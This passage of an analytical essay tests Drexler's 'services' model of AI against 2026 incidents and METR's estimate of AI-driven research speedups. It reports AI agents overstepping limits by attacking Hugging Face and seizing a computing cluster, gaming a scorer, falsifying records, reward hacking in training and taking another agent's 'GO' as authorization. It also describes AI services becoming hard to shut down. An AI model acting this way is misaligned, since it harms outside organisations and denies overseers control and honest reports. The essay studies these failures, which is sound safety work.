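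A lack of precedent can also make a request hard to divide among narrow services. Shah had suggested adding services that predict how disruptive a new technology will be. Dai doubted that a narrow system could do this, because there are few historical examples and the next technology may not resemble them. A general reasoner might manage it, but by the time one existed, AI would already have produced many risky technologies, and the general reasoner could replace many of the narrow services. Dai worried that the services people most need for safety may arrive after simpler ones that increase the danger.

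Shah answered that people can often break a large question into smaller ones until each is easy to answer. He presented this as a general expectation and had no design for the forecasting service. Neither he nor Dai could settle by argument whether questions in cancer research or technology forecasting can be broken down this way. Dai's point about joining a planner to an executor doesn't depend on whether they can, because it requires only one planner good enough to be worth connecting.

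### How a harmless builder makes a harmful product

A builder does not need goals of its own to produce an agent with a harmful goal. Even a fixed builder that stops after every order can do so. Drexler accepts this, and writes that comprehensive services would include building unaligned AGI agents, meaning agents whose goals conflict with what people want.

This can happen most simply when someone gives the builder a bad order, such as the insurer's open-ended goal of keeping the cost of claims down. The builder delivers a system with that goal and the authority to pursue it, and the new system finds that it can cut costs by making the claim form so long that people give up. A careful builder would have asked about this, but developers who reward a builder for finishing quickly give it a reason not to ask.

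A planning tool could recommend that it be turned into an agent, even if it has no desire for power. *Tools want to become agents* considers a tool that someone asks for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be more capable than anything else its owner has, so the best plan may be to turn it into an agent and let it do the work.

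A flawed training signal can do similar damage even when the order is sensible. Suppose the insurer asks for a fraud detector, and the builder scores each version by how many claims it rejects without losing an appeal. That score rewards finding fraud, but it also rewards rejecting claims from people who are too ill or too busy to appeal. A detector that does this will pass testing if the builder tests it with the same score.

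Some real products have been trained for goals beyond the task a user sees. Drexler mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot trained partly to keep conversations going as long as possible. Gwern describes how YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video a person would watch with one that learned from the later effects of its recommendations. A researcher on the project said that the new system could "lead the users toward a different state". Gwern also calls Google Maps a possible "secret agent", because if Google adjusts it to increase use and revenue, and drivers follow its directions, the supposed tool is acting on the roads.

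Shah raises a harder version of this problem, which he calls inner optimizers. Training can produce a system that itself searches for ways to reach some goal, and that goal may match the training score only in the situations that came up in training, so the builder would see good scores throughout training. Drexler's distinction between a training algorithm and its product does not remove this risk, because the product itself has the mismatched goal.

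People disagree about how likely training is to produce such systems. Shah argued that, in Drexler's picture, a system becomes good at something only through practice. Its first attempts to escape its limits would be clumsy and wouldn't help with the task, so training would discourage them. Donald Hobson, another commenter, replied that an algorithm this easily discouraged would not be very intelligent, since people can see that a good plan probably exists, work it out and succeed the first time. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, claims more broadly that AI becomes more driven as developers train it to be more effective. This is plausible for long, difficult tasks, where a system that gives up at the first obstacle scores badly, but persisting within a task is different from having a goal that continues after it.

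Selection can produce harmful behaviour even if every order and every training signal is sound. Suppose the insurer removes unpopular services every quarter, and the builder replaces them with copies of the survivors. One service in a hundred happens to store records that other departments need, so managers are slower to remove it. An ordinary service has a 20 per cent chance of removal each quarter, and this one has 10 per cent. After *n* quarters, the odds that a randomly chosen service has this feature are

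*(1/99) × (0.9/0.8)ⁿ*

After five years, about 10 per cent of the services have it, and after ten years more than half do. The insurer's services are now, as a set, very hard to shut down, though nobody asked for this and no service has survival as a goal. Drexler calls such tendencies "tropisms", after the way plants grow towards light, and argues that they don't turn a diffuse system into an agent with a will. He is right that they don't give the system a will, but the insurer would still struggle to shut it down.

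His more practical reply is that harmful interactions among services will be routine, so researchers will have studied many of them before any becomes catastrophic. This is reassuring about failures people notice early, but a fraud detector that exploits people who never complain could run for years undetected.

### What each side would expect to see

Both sides expect AI to take over more and more AI research, so the share of code that Claude writes at Anthropic isn't evidence for either side. They disagree about how the systems doing that research will change as they improve.

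| What to watch | If builders become unified agents | If builders remain services |
|---|---|---|
| Design | One model learns new tasks without a new order, and separate components fall out of use | General models keep using specialized components that people can test |
| Human decisions | Approval becomes a formality, even for strategy | Routine approvals disappear, but people still set objectives and choose between plans |
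| Goals | Systems with open-ended goals clearly outperform those with limited orders | Limited orders with fixed budgets do about as well |
| Training | Systems trained on longer and harder tasks exceed their instructions more often | Stronger optimization reduces such behaviour when developers count its costs |
| Warning | Dangerous agents appear soon after the services needed to build them | Small failures and useful defences come well before dangerous agents |

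The row on design is the least useful for judging danger, because a single model can serve many customers with limited orders. The row on goals comes closest to the main disagreement. A laboratory could test it by giving the same model the same research problem and computing budget in two trials. In one, people would divide the work into limited orders and choose among the results. In the other, the model would receive only the overall goal. Similar results would support Drexler's claim that agents add little. If the open-ended trial did much better, and the gap grew with each new model, the results would favor Ngo and Gwern. The trials would need to last months, since a system that plans a year ahead may accomplish little in its first week.

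## How AI systems that do development work are built and behave

As Ngo expected, developers in 2026 use one general model for many tasks. Most of these tasks still resemble Drexler's services, with a request, a budget and an end. Agents do not always stay within these limits, and in July 2026 about 700 agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, went far beyond theirs.

### One model for many jobs

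Many readers of Drexler's 2019 report pictured companies training a new model for each task, with as little computing power as the task allowed. This made sense while training was cheap. Suppose instead that it costs *F* to teach a model language, reasoning and general knowledge, and *c* to adapt it to one task. For *N* tasks, the two approaches cost

*separate models: N × (F + c)*

*one shared model: F + N × c*

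If *F* is $100 million and *c* is $1 million, the first service costs $101 million either way. Fifty services cost $5.05 billion with separate models and $150 million with a shared one.

If each task needed a separate model, companies would start with the tasks that are cheapest to automate and work gradually towards the expensive ones. When many tasks depend on one shared model, companies can automate little until that model is good enough, and then they can automate a great deal at once. How sudden this change is depends on how smoothly models become more general from one generation to the next.

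Running costs, however, favor specialized models for some tasks. An insurer that sorts a million claims would rather pay for a small model trained only to sort them, but a system that advises its chief executive needs so many abilities that narrowing it would save little. Some specialization therefore persists, but the specialized models are built from the same original model, so a fault in that model can affect them all.

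In 2023 Drexler acknowledged that language models had developed very differently from how he had expected. He argued that generality makes specialization easier, because a general model needs little adapting to each task. He conceded more about agents, saying that general ones might be easier to build than he had supposed because one network now held abilities he had thought developers would struggle to integrate. He still knew of no persuasive argument that one unified agent would be safer or more useful than several agents with limited tasks.

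Some critics thought the evidence had turned more decisively against Drexler. They compared his forecast with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expected advanced AI to act as one agent even if it ran as many copies. Every copy of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had the same training and largely the same values, so they saw no reason for the copies to form factions. Drexler's defenders replied that GPT-4 answered a request and stopped, as a service does, and that nobody had yet watched a large group of copies coordinate. OpenAI's agents provided an example of such coordination three years later.

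### How a laboratory puts agents to work

Each agent in a fleet is a separate run of a trained model, with its own instructions, tools and computing budget. Software called a harness passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the commands run in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that restricts what they can do and whether they can affect anything outside it. OpenAI intends its agents to work alone in most training and testing, but in some cases an agent can delegate part of its task to other agents and exchange messages with them.

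Such a fleet also did most of the research for the investigation of the July attack. Two staff members of METR, which tests what AI systems can do unaided, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how they used OpenAI's public model GPT-5.6 Sol to study about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for a person to read in that time.

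The researchers ran twelve searches, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. Copies of Sol read every transcript, listed the relevant entries and rated them from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample, sometimes sent a subordinate to read a whole transcript, and wrote up the results. The researchers chose the questions and checked what they could of more than a thousand pages of analysis. They found that the agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and that Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

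Drexler's model describes most of this arrangement well, but not the choice of Sol as reviewer. Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that Sol had misled them about it.

| Feature | Practice in 2026 | Fit with the services picture |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | One general model does many kinds of work | Poor, though Drexler accepted this in 2023 |
| Tasks | Each agent receives an order and a budget | Good |
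| Learning | Training changes the model, and ordinary use does not | Good, if agents cannot pass discoveries to one another |
| Delegation | Some agents give orders to other agents | Good, if people can follow the orders |
| Checking | The reviewer may be a copy of the model under review | Poor, because Drexler relies on diverse checkers |

### The Hugging Face attack

ExploitGym is a test of hacking ability. An agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI used the test to learn what its models could do, so it ran the test without many of the safeguards it applies for customers. From 7 July, it launched tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI intended the agents to have no contact with one another and no internet access.

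Many of the agents had impossible tasks. Wijk and colleagues estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken through the specified flaw. On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these found that it could leave text in a shared internal service where others would see it, and it asked for help. More than 50 agents joined the resulting message board within hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 had used it and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

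About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They combined login credentials they found on the internet with previously unknown software flaws, took control of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. About 95 per cent of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on Sol. Some agents coordinated the others. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinator.

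Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, a day after a security alert. By then, agents had also gained administrator control of a computing cluster that supported OpenAI's research. One of OpenAI's teams had seen agents using an earlier message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was.

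The attack undermines two parts of Drexler's case. In 2023 he described lasting memory and communication between models as features that developers could leave out. OpenAI had not given these agents a way to communicate, but they improvised a channel that also served as a shared memory. He also argued that testers can rely on a fixed version of a system. The models stayed fixed throughout the attack, but a method that one agent worked out could reach hundreds of others in a few hours, so testing a single agent would not have revealed what the group could do.

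### What the agents were after

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking through Hugging Face's data for solutions to the test, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The later investigation found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected a scorer to check how each agent got its flag. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so they could have submitted the flags on the first day and passed.

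Sol sorted the reasons 100 agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not check Sol's sorting closely.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
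| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents' tasks explain much of this. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore

*(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47*

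times as likely to come up there as any other. If the agents had wanted access to computers for its own sake, those with easier tasks would have had the same reason to join. Perhaps they finished before they came across the board. But an agent with plans beyond its task could have put off submitting its answer, since submission ended the run.

The agents understood their instructions, which told them to use only the specified flaw. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents noted that the attack was outside their task, and none concluded that it was allowed. A few refused to take part. One agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to data, but dropped the idea when another objected that this would be manipulation. Such objections rarely stopped anyone, and more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. No agent tried to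 alert a person, and at most six considered it. The board attracted agents that were stuck and had time left, so the 90 per cent figure cannot be generalised to all the agents OpenAI launched.

Many agents also looked for ways to falsify the record of their own actions. At least 96 transcripts contain false entries, all apparently small trials. The agents reasoned about deceiving the scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they were hiding their actions from people. This is some evidence against a concealed long-term plan, though Sol did the searching.

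### Wider goals, but not clearly lasting ones

An agent's goals can extend beyond its task in scope or in time, and the July evidence is stronger on scope. Some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own runs because the results would help others. One agent with a large budget left agreed to end its run early for the same reason, after other agents pressed it to. It reasoned that its chance of passing was already close to zero. That makes the sacrifice smaller, but an agent concerned only with its own score would have gained nothing by ending early.

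OpenAI believes the unauthorized communication came from training agents to work as a team. Its agents also gave too much weight to what their teammates told them. One agent paused because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's system. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorization. In Drexler's model a client sets the limits of the job, but here another agent took that role.

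There is less evidence that any agent's goals would have outlasted the test. The coordinator that gave those nine agents their assignments seems to have stopped pursuing Hugging Face once the search found nothing that would help trick the scorer. Another agent removed one of its own experiments minutes before submitting, because it might have kept the agent from passing.

The group's project outlasted individual members. The agent that started the board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. After 13 July, a later set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted its methods. This resembles Drexler's "tropisms" more than a single will, because the plans survived in files that any agent could pick up. But the difference may have mattered little to the people trying to stop the attack.

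The group's behaviour also bears on the 2023 argument, because it shows that copies of one model can share an aim without acting as one agent. Agents joined the common project with almost no bargaining, as Yudkowsky's side would expect of copies. But they blocked one another's work and ignored requests to wait. After one accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 adopted digital signatures to prove who they were. Some agents took destructive action to stop the others from transferring private data.

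### Smaller cases at Anthropic and in Britain

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models entered the real systems of three organizations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of errors in setting up the test environments, which outside companies supplied.

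A model that attacks a company it believes is imaginary is following its instructions, so its behavior becomes informative once it sees signs that the company is real. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the three models, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal prototype, each behaved differently at that point. Models from the same developer therefore don't necessarily treat the same kind of limit alike.

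The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident a few days after OpenAI's disclosure. It ran a hacking test 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by Sol, which was running without its usual filters against cyber misuse. The institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), dates the activity to 25 to 28 July and describes the attempts as unsuccessful, with no known harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute also saw "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours".

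Unauthorized action occurred in about 8 per cent of AISI's 122 runs and in one in 23,500 of Anthropic's. These rates are not comparable, because AISI counted failed attempts in one small evaluation, while Anthropic counted actual entry into real systems across a very large number of runs. AISI's result does show that unauthorized action can occur even in a small number of runs.

### Which limits failed

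Drexler proposes to prevent overreach by lowering a system's score for the computing it uses and the side effects it causes. The July agents had large budgets and, as far as they could tell, a scorer that checked only the flag and how they got it. They faced no penalty for harming Hugging Face. The attack therefore shows what can happen without such penalties, but not whether the penalties would work.

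The attack is evidence against the simpler claim that a limited task gives a system no reason to gather resources. Two-thirds of the sampled agents joined partly to obtain infrastructure or credentials, even though their only task was to pass a test. A limited task that cannot be completed has no natural end, so almost any new resource might help. The attack subsided only after many runs stopped at once on 12 July, probably because of some outside process, and Hugging Face then shut out the remaining agents.

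The same weakness appeared in ordinary development work. During training, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software package. The agent used a flaw in the testing interface to reach the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. In a training run that contributed to the research model, the rewards reinforced such cheating, and it became more common as training went on. Drexler's critics predicted this for systems trained on harder tasks. But the training did not account for the harm of cheating, so it is not a fair test of his view either. OpenAI has since expanded its use of scoring that rewards an agent for recognizing a broken task and stopping, which is closer to a fair test.

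The harness and instructions around a model also make a large difference. In a later test, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions. This is a reason to examine the whole service as well as the model. But a developer can remove much of the protection by leaving those parts out, as OpenAI did in July. A hundredfold reduction from 700 attackers would also still leave seven, and a single agent was enough to start the board.

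Nobody outside OpenAI has established how far training caused the behaviour. The company's agreement with Wijk and colleagues excluded that question, as well as whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR wants independent investigators to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether a developer's remedies address the cause. The Decoder reports that this could take weeks or months. An obvious experiment would give the research model both possible and impossible tasks, with and without a penalty for side effects, but the investigators had no access to the model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers had none either.

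## Whether AI-built AI speeds up its own development

The agents in OpenAI's July test were working on hacking problems, but laboratories also give similar agents much of the work of developing the next model. If that model does the work better, its successor may arrive sooner. I. J. Good expected this loop to cause an intelligence explosion, and Drexler expected research to speed up with no obvious limit. The outcome depends on how much of the work AI can take over and how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

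Until recently, almost all the figures on how much AI speeds up its own development came from the laboratories building it. In November 2026, METR published a detailed outside assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the speedup to AI.

### The work that stays slow

Gwern used Amdahl's law to argue that human overseers would hold up fast machines. The same law limits what a laboratory gains by automating research. Suppose AI takes over a fraction *f* of the work and does it *s* times as fast, while people do the rest at their old speed. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

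*1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)*

If AI does 80 per cent of the work ten times faster, this comes to

*1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6*

A project that used to take 100 days now takes 28, because AI does 80 days of the work in 8 and people still take 20 days to do the rest. Even if the AI worked instantly, the project would take 20 days, so the speedup could not exceed a factor of five. If the laboratory could hand over 95 per cent of the work at the same tenfold speed, the project would take 14.5 days. Once AI is fast, a laboratory gains more by giving it new kinds of tasks than by making it faster at the old ones.

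*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Coding agents have made significant progress on the design stage, which includes writing and debugging code. They can do less to shorten a training run that needs three weeks on a large cluster, because the computation takes about as long whoever wrote the code.

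The formula can understate the gain, because researchers change what they work on when part of the work becomes faster. A team that gets its code written overnight may drop a project that needs many meetings and start one that needs many small programs. But the formula describes a single jump. With *f* and *s* fixed, the laboratory stays at 3.6 times its original speed. The pace keeps rising only if each new model takes over more of the work or does it faster.

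### When better software pays for more research

Part of AI progress comes from getting the same ability from less computing power. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, estimate that this efficiency has improved roughly threefold a year over the past decade. Such gains could let AI speed up its own development without any new chips. If the software needs half the computing power, a laboratory can run twice as many AI systems doing research on the machines it already has, and those systems could look for further savings.

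Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling total research makes the software four times as efficient. If *r* is 0.5, the software becomes only about 1.4 times as efficient, because researchers have already used up the easier ideas.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Let *A* be the efficiency of the software and *R* the total research so far, in suitable units:

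*A = Rʳ*

*dR/dt = A*

The second equation means that better software produces research at a proportionally higher rate. Each doubling of *A* then takes

*2^(1/r − 1)*

times as long as the doubling before it. The table starts from a first doubling that takes 12 months.

| Returns to research | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Time for all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | 2.6 years |
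| *r* = 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 4 years |
| *r* = 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | 15 years |

When *r* is 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth, and they note that finite systems normally reach limits long before that, so their growth follows an S-curve. Nobody knows when growth would start to level off for AI research. If it did so after six doublings, the software would still have become 64 times as efficient in about three years.

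When *r* is 0.5, the software keeps improving but the feedback loop fades even though AI does all the research, so complete automation is not enough for an explosion. Faster progress does not prove that the loop can sustain itself either, because a laboratory with low returns can speed up for years by buying chips and hiring people at a growing rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, discusses a new paper that models whether the feedback could be strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

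### Computing power, judgement and messy work

Eth and Davidson (2025) think improvements in software alone could plausibly accelerate AI development. Chan and colleagues draw on their argument and add that a laboratory could run many copies of an AI researcher at once, day and night, for as long as it had the computing power. They acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence for this scenario so far and that shortages of computing power could dampen the acceleration.

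Computing power matters because AI researchers learn from experiments. Twice as many researchers sharing the same chips can't each run as many experiments as before. To put this into the model, suppose that doubling the efficiency of the software multiplies useful research effort by *2^k*. If *k* is 1, research effort doubles, as in the table. If *k* is 0.5, it rises by only about 41 per cent because the extra researchers spend time waiting for chips. Each doubling now takes

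*2^(1/r − k)*

times as long as the last. With returns of 1.5 and no shortage of chips, each doubling takes about a fifth less time than the one before. With the same returns and *k* at 0.5, each takes about 12 per cent longer. Two people can therefore agree on how fast the good ideas run out and still disagree about whether AI research will take off.

Someone who expects a take-off can reply that efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that a better researcher needs fewer experiments. This argument works well for methods that a laboratory can test on small models, but less well for methods whose value appears only in the largest training runs, where each trial uses a large part of the company's chips.

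Judgement could be the other slow part. The Decoder reported that Anthropic wrote in June that it was "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods could give a model good research taste. The company also argued that breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most progress in between is incremental work of the kind Claude now does well. On this view, AI could speed up research considerably while people still supplied the important ideas. The bottleneck formula supports this at first, but it also implies that the gain levels off if people still have to choose the ideas.

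AI has made some progress on choosing research ideas. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Picking the better of two existing ideas is easier than finding a direction worth a year's work, but it could still save a lot of computing power by helping laboratories drop weak ideas early and use their chips for the rest.

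The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the evidence that AI can do long tasks. Forecasters often rely on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need. Naam compares these with data on OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI, where the work is messier and the tasks AI can handle are much shorter. He finds that between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. He argues that benchmarks favour neat tasks because a machine has to be able to mark the answers.

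METR found a similar gap in a March 2026 study listed in its *Notes*: project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests. That study used models that are now old, and neither it nor Naam's data settles what is happening at Anthropic, which Naam says has not released comparable data. His objection still matters for the feedback model because research is messy work. An AI system that improves only on neat tasks may score much higher and still contribute little more to its successor.

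### What the laboratories count

The laboratories' own figures on automation measure very different things.

| Measure | What the company counts | Reported figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code | Newly merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80 per cent in May 2026 | Includes none of the decisions about what to build |
| Code per engineer | Lines of code per engineer per day at Anthropic, compared with 2021–2024 | 8 times as much in the second quarter of 2026 | Rewards long-winded code |
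| Research led by Claude | AI research that Claude leads under human supervision | 26 per cent in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February | Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings |
| Staff estimates | How much more Anthropic's employees think they produce with AI | About 12 times as much in October 2026 | Quick answers to informal polls |
| OpenAI's "research intern" | Well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days | OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached this level | People still direct the work and set priorities |

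OpenAI's next goal is to build a full AI researcher by March 2028. The company believes it is making strong progress towards one, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

None of these figures directly measures the pace of AI progress. Anthropic reports the eightfold rise in code but calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, the rise implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output under every standard economic model he considered. He notes that others at METR disagree.

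A simplified example makes the reasoning easier to follow. Suppose a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else, and that code has a weight of one third:

*output = code^(1/3) × other work^(2/3)*

If output grows with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code doubles output. But if the new code is so wordy that eight lines do the work of three old ones, output rises by only about 44 per cent. The result depends heavily on the quality of the code, which a line count doesn't measure.

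Even estimates as high as the staff's are compatible with a much smaller gain for the company. If AI makes people 12 times as fast on 55 per cent of the research process and doesn't speed up the rest, the bottleneck formula implies that the whole process is twice as fast. A few months earlier, Anthropic's employees had reported about half as much benefit from the Mythos 5 model. Under the same assumptions, a sixfold gain would have made the whole process 1.8 times as fast, so the later doubling of individual productivity would have added only about a tenth to the company's pace.

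### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its researchers had worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and efficiency, staffing data, spending on AI agents and internal survey results. They also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information that it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics for the same reason.

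METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before.

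| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range from different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Estimate that includes other laboratories' models | 1.4 |

The last two rows come from *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The figure of 1.4 may mean that Anthropic sped up more than its competitors, perhaps partly by catching up with them. It may also reflect METR's access to Anthropic's unreleased models, since Anthropic's competitors may have had better models that nobody outside those companies could test.

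The result depends heavily on unreleased models. Three of them, which the assessment calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend.

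The estimate also depends on where the faster period is taken to begin. When Anthropic released figures for Mythos Preview in April, the trend became 1.9 times as steep if the change was placed at Opus 4.5, and more than four times as steep if it was placed one model later, at Opus 4.6. With so few models after the change, one very good model can shift the result a lot. Later data have made the estimate firmer, but the confidence interval is still wide.

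METR says its estimate could be too high or too low. The index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and Anthropic's early progress may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. But some growth rates had recently risen further, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

### What Anthropic removed

In exchange for access, Anthropic could redact anything in the assessment that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the conclusions depended on it. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

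Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is serious, because a public account of which methods worked best could increase the danger METR was trying to assess.

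METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. It also writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its staff disagreed about it. Readers can partly examine the 1.9 figure, but they have little way to check how METR got from that figure to its views about causes and bottlenecks.

METR does not accept payment for its assessments, though AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. People who had expected a small effect changed their minds after seeing the private data, which gives some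 reason to trust the conclusion.

### How much of the doubling comes from AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025 than they do now.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power that goes into making a model, was not the cause. If so, the rest of Anthropic's research must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Genewein and colleagues' rough figures for the whole industry give a sense of the size. Cheaper hardware multiplies the available computing power by about 1.5 a year, growing investment by 2.5 and better algorithms by 3. Together they give

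*1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11*

times as much effective computing power each year. Doubling that pace means fitting two years of growth into one, or a factor of about 127. If hardware and investment still contribute only 3.75, algorithms have to contribute about 34 instead of 3, which is a little more than three times their old pace. Anthropic's actual figures will differ, and the calculation assumes that a model's abilities rise by the same amount each time effective computing power multiplies by a given factor. But it explains why METR thought a clear acceleration would be surprising. It also gives a reason to take the lower estimates seriously.

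In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez considers other explanations for the acceleration and reports that hiring, new data and a research breakthrough may have started it but can't explain why it has lasted. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found an earlier acceleration that seemed to begin with the reasoning models of 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new training method like theirs can raise the pace for a while even if people do all the research.

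METR's interviews and surveys are consistent with a doubling caused by AI, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the staff polls as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. Staff also told METR that AI mainly helps people with their research and makes few fully autonomous contributions, although there were signs that this would soon change. In McCandlish's summary, METR's view is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

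The doubling is therefore evidence of recursive improvement but not of recursive self-improvement in Anthropic's strict sense. Drexler predicted something similar, with people directing research that AI tools make faster and faster. His critics can answer that people are still in charge because the tools are not yet good enough to replace them.

### Whether Anthropic had already reached twofold

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident in this judgement than before, because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further gains.

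METR's doubling seems to contradict Anthropic, but the two compare different things. METR compares the pace in October with the pace of an earlier period. Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI. Suppose the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase. Without AI the pace would now be 1.2, so AI makes the research

*2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7*

times as fast. At METR's upper figure of 3, the pace without AI would be 1.4, and AI would make the research about 2.1 times as fast. Anthropic's statement could therefore have been correct in August, and might even have been correct in October, although METR's range includes values at which it would be false.

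An estimate can be well out of date after a few months when the pace of development is changing. The Risk Report assessed the models of mid-July, before Anthropic had finished Models 3 and 4. A later document about a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR explained that its own figure was higher because it included newer models.

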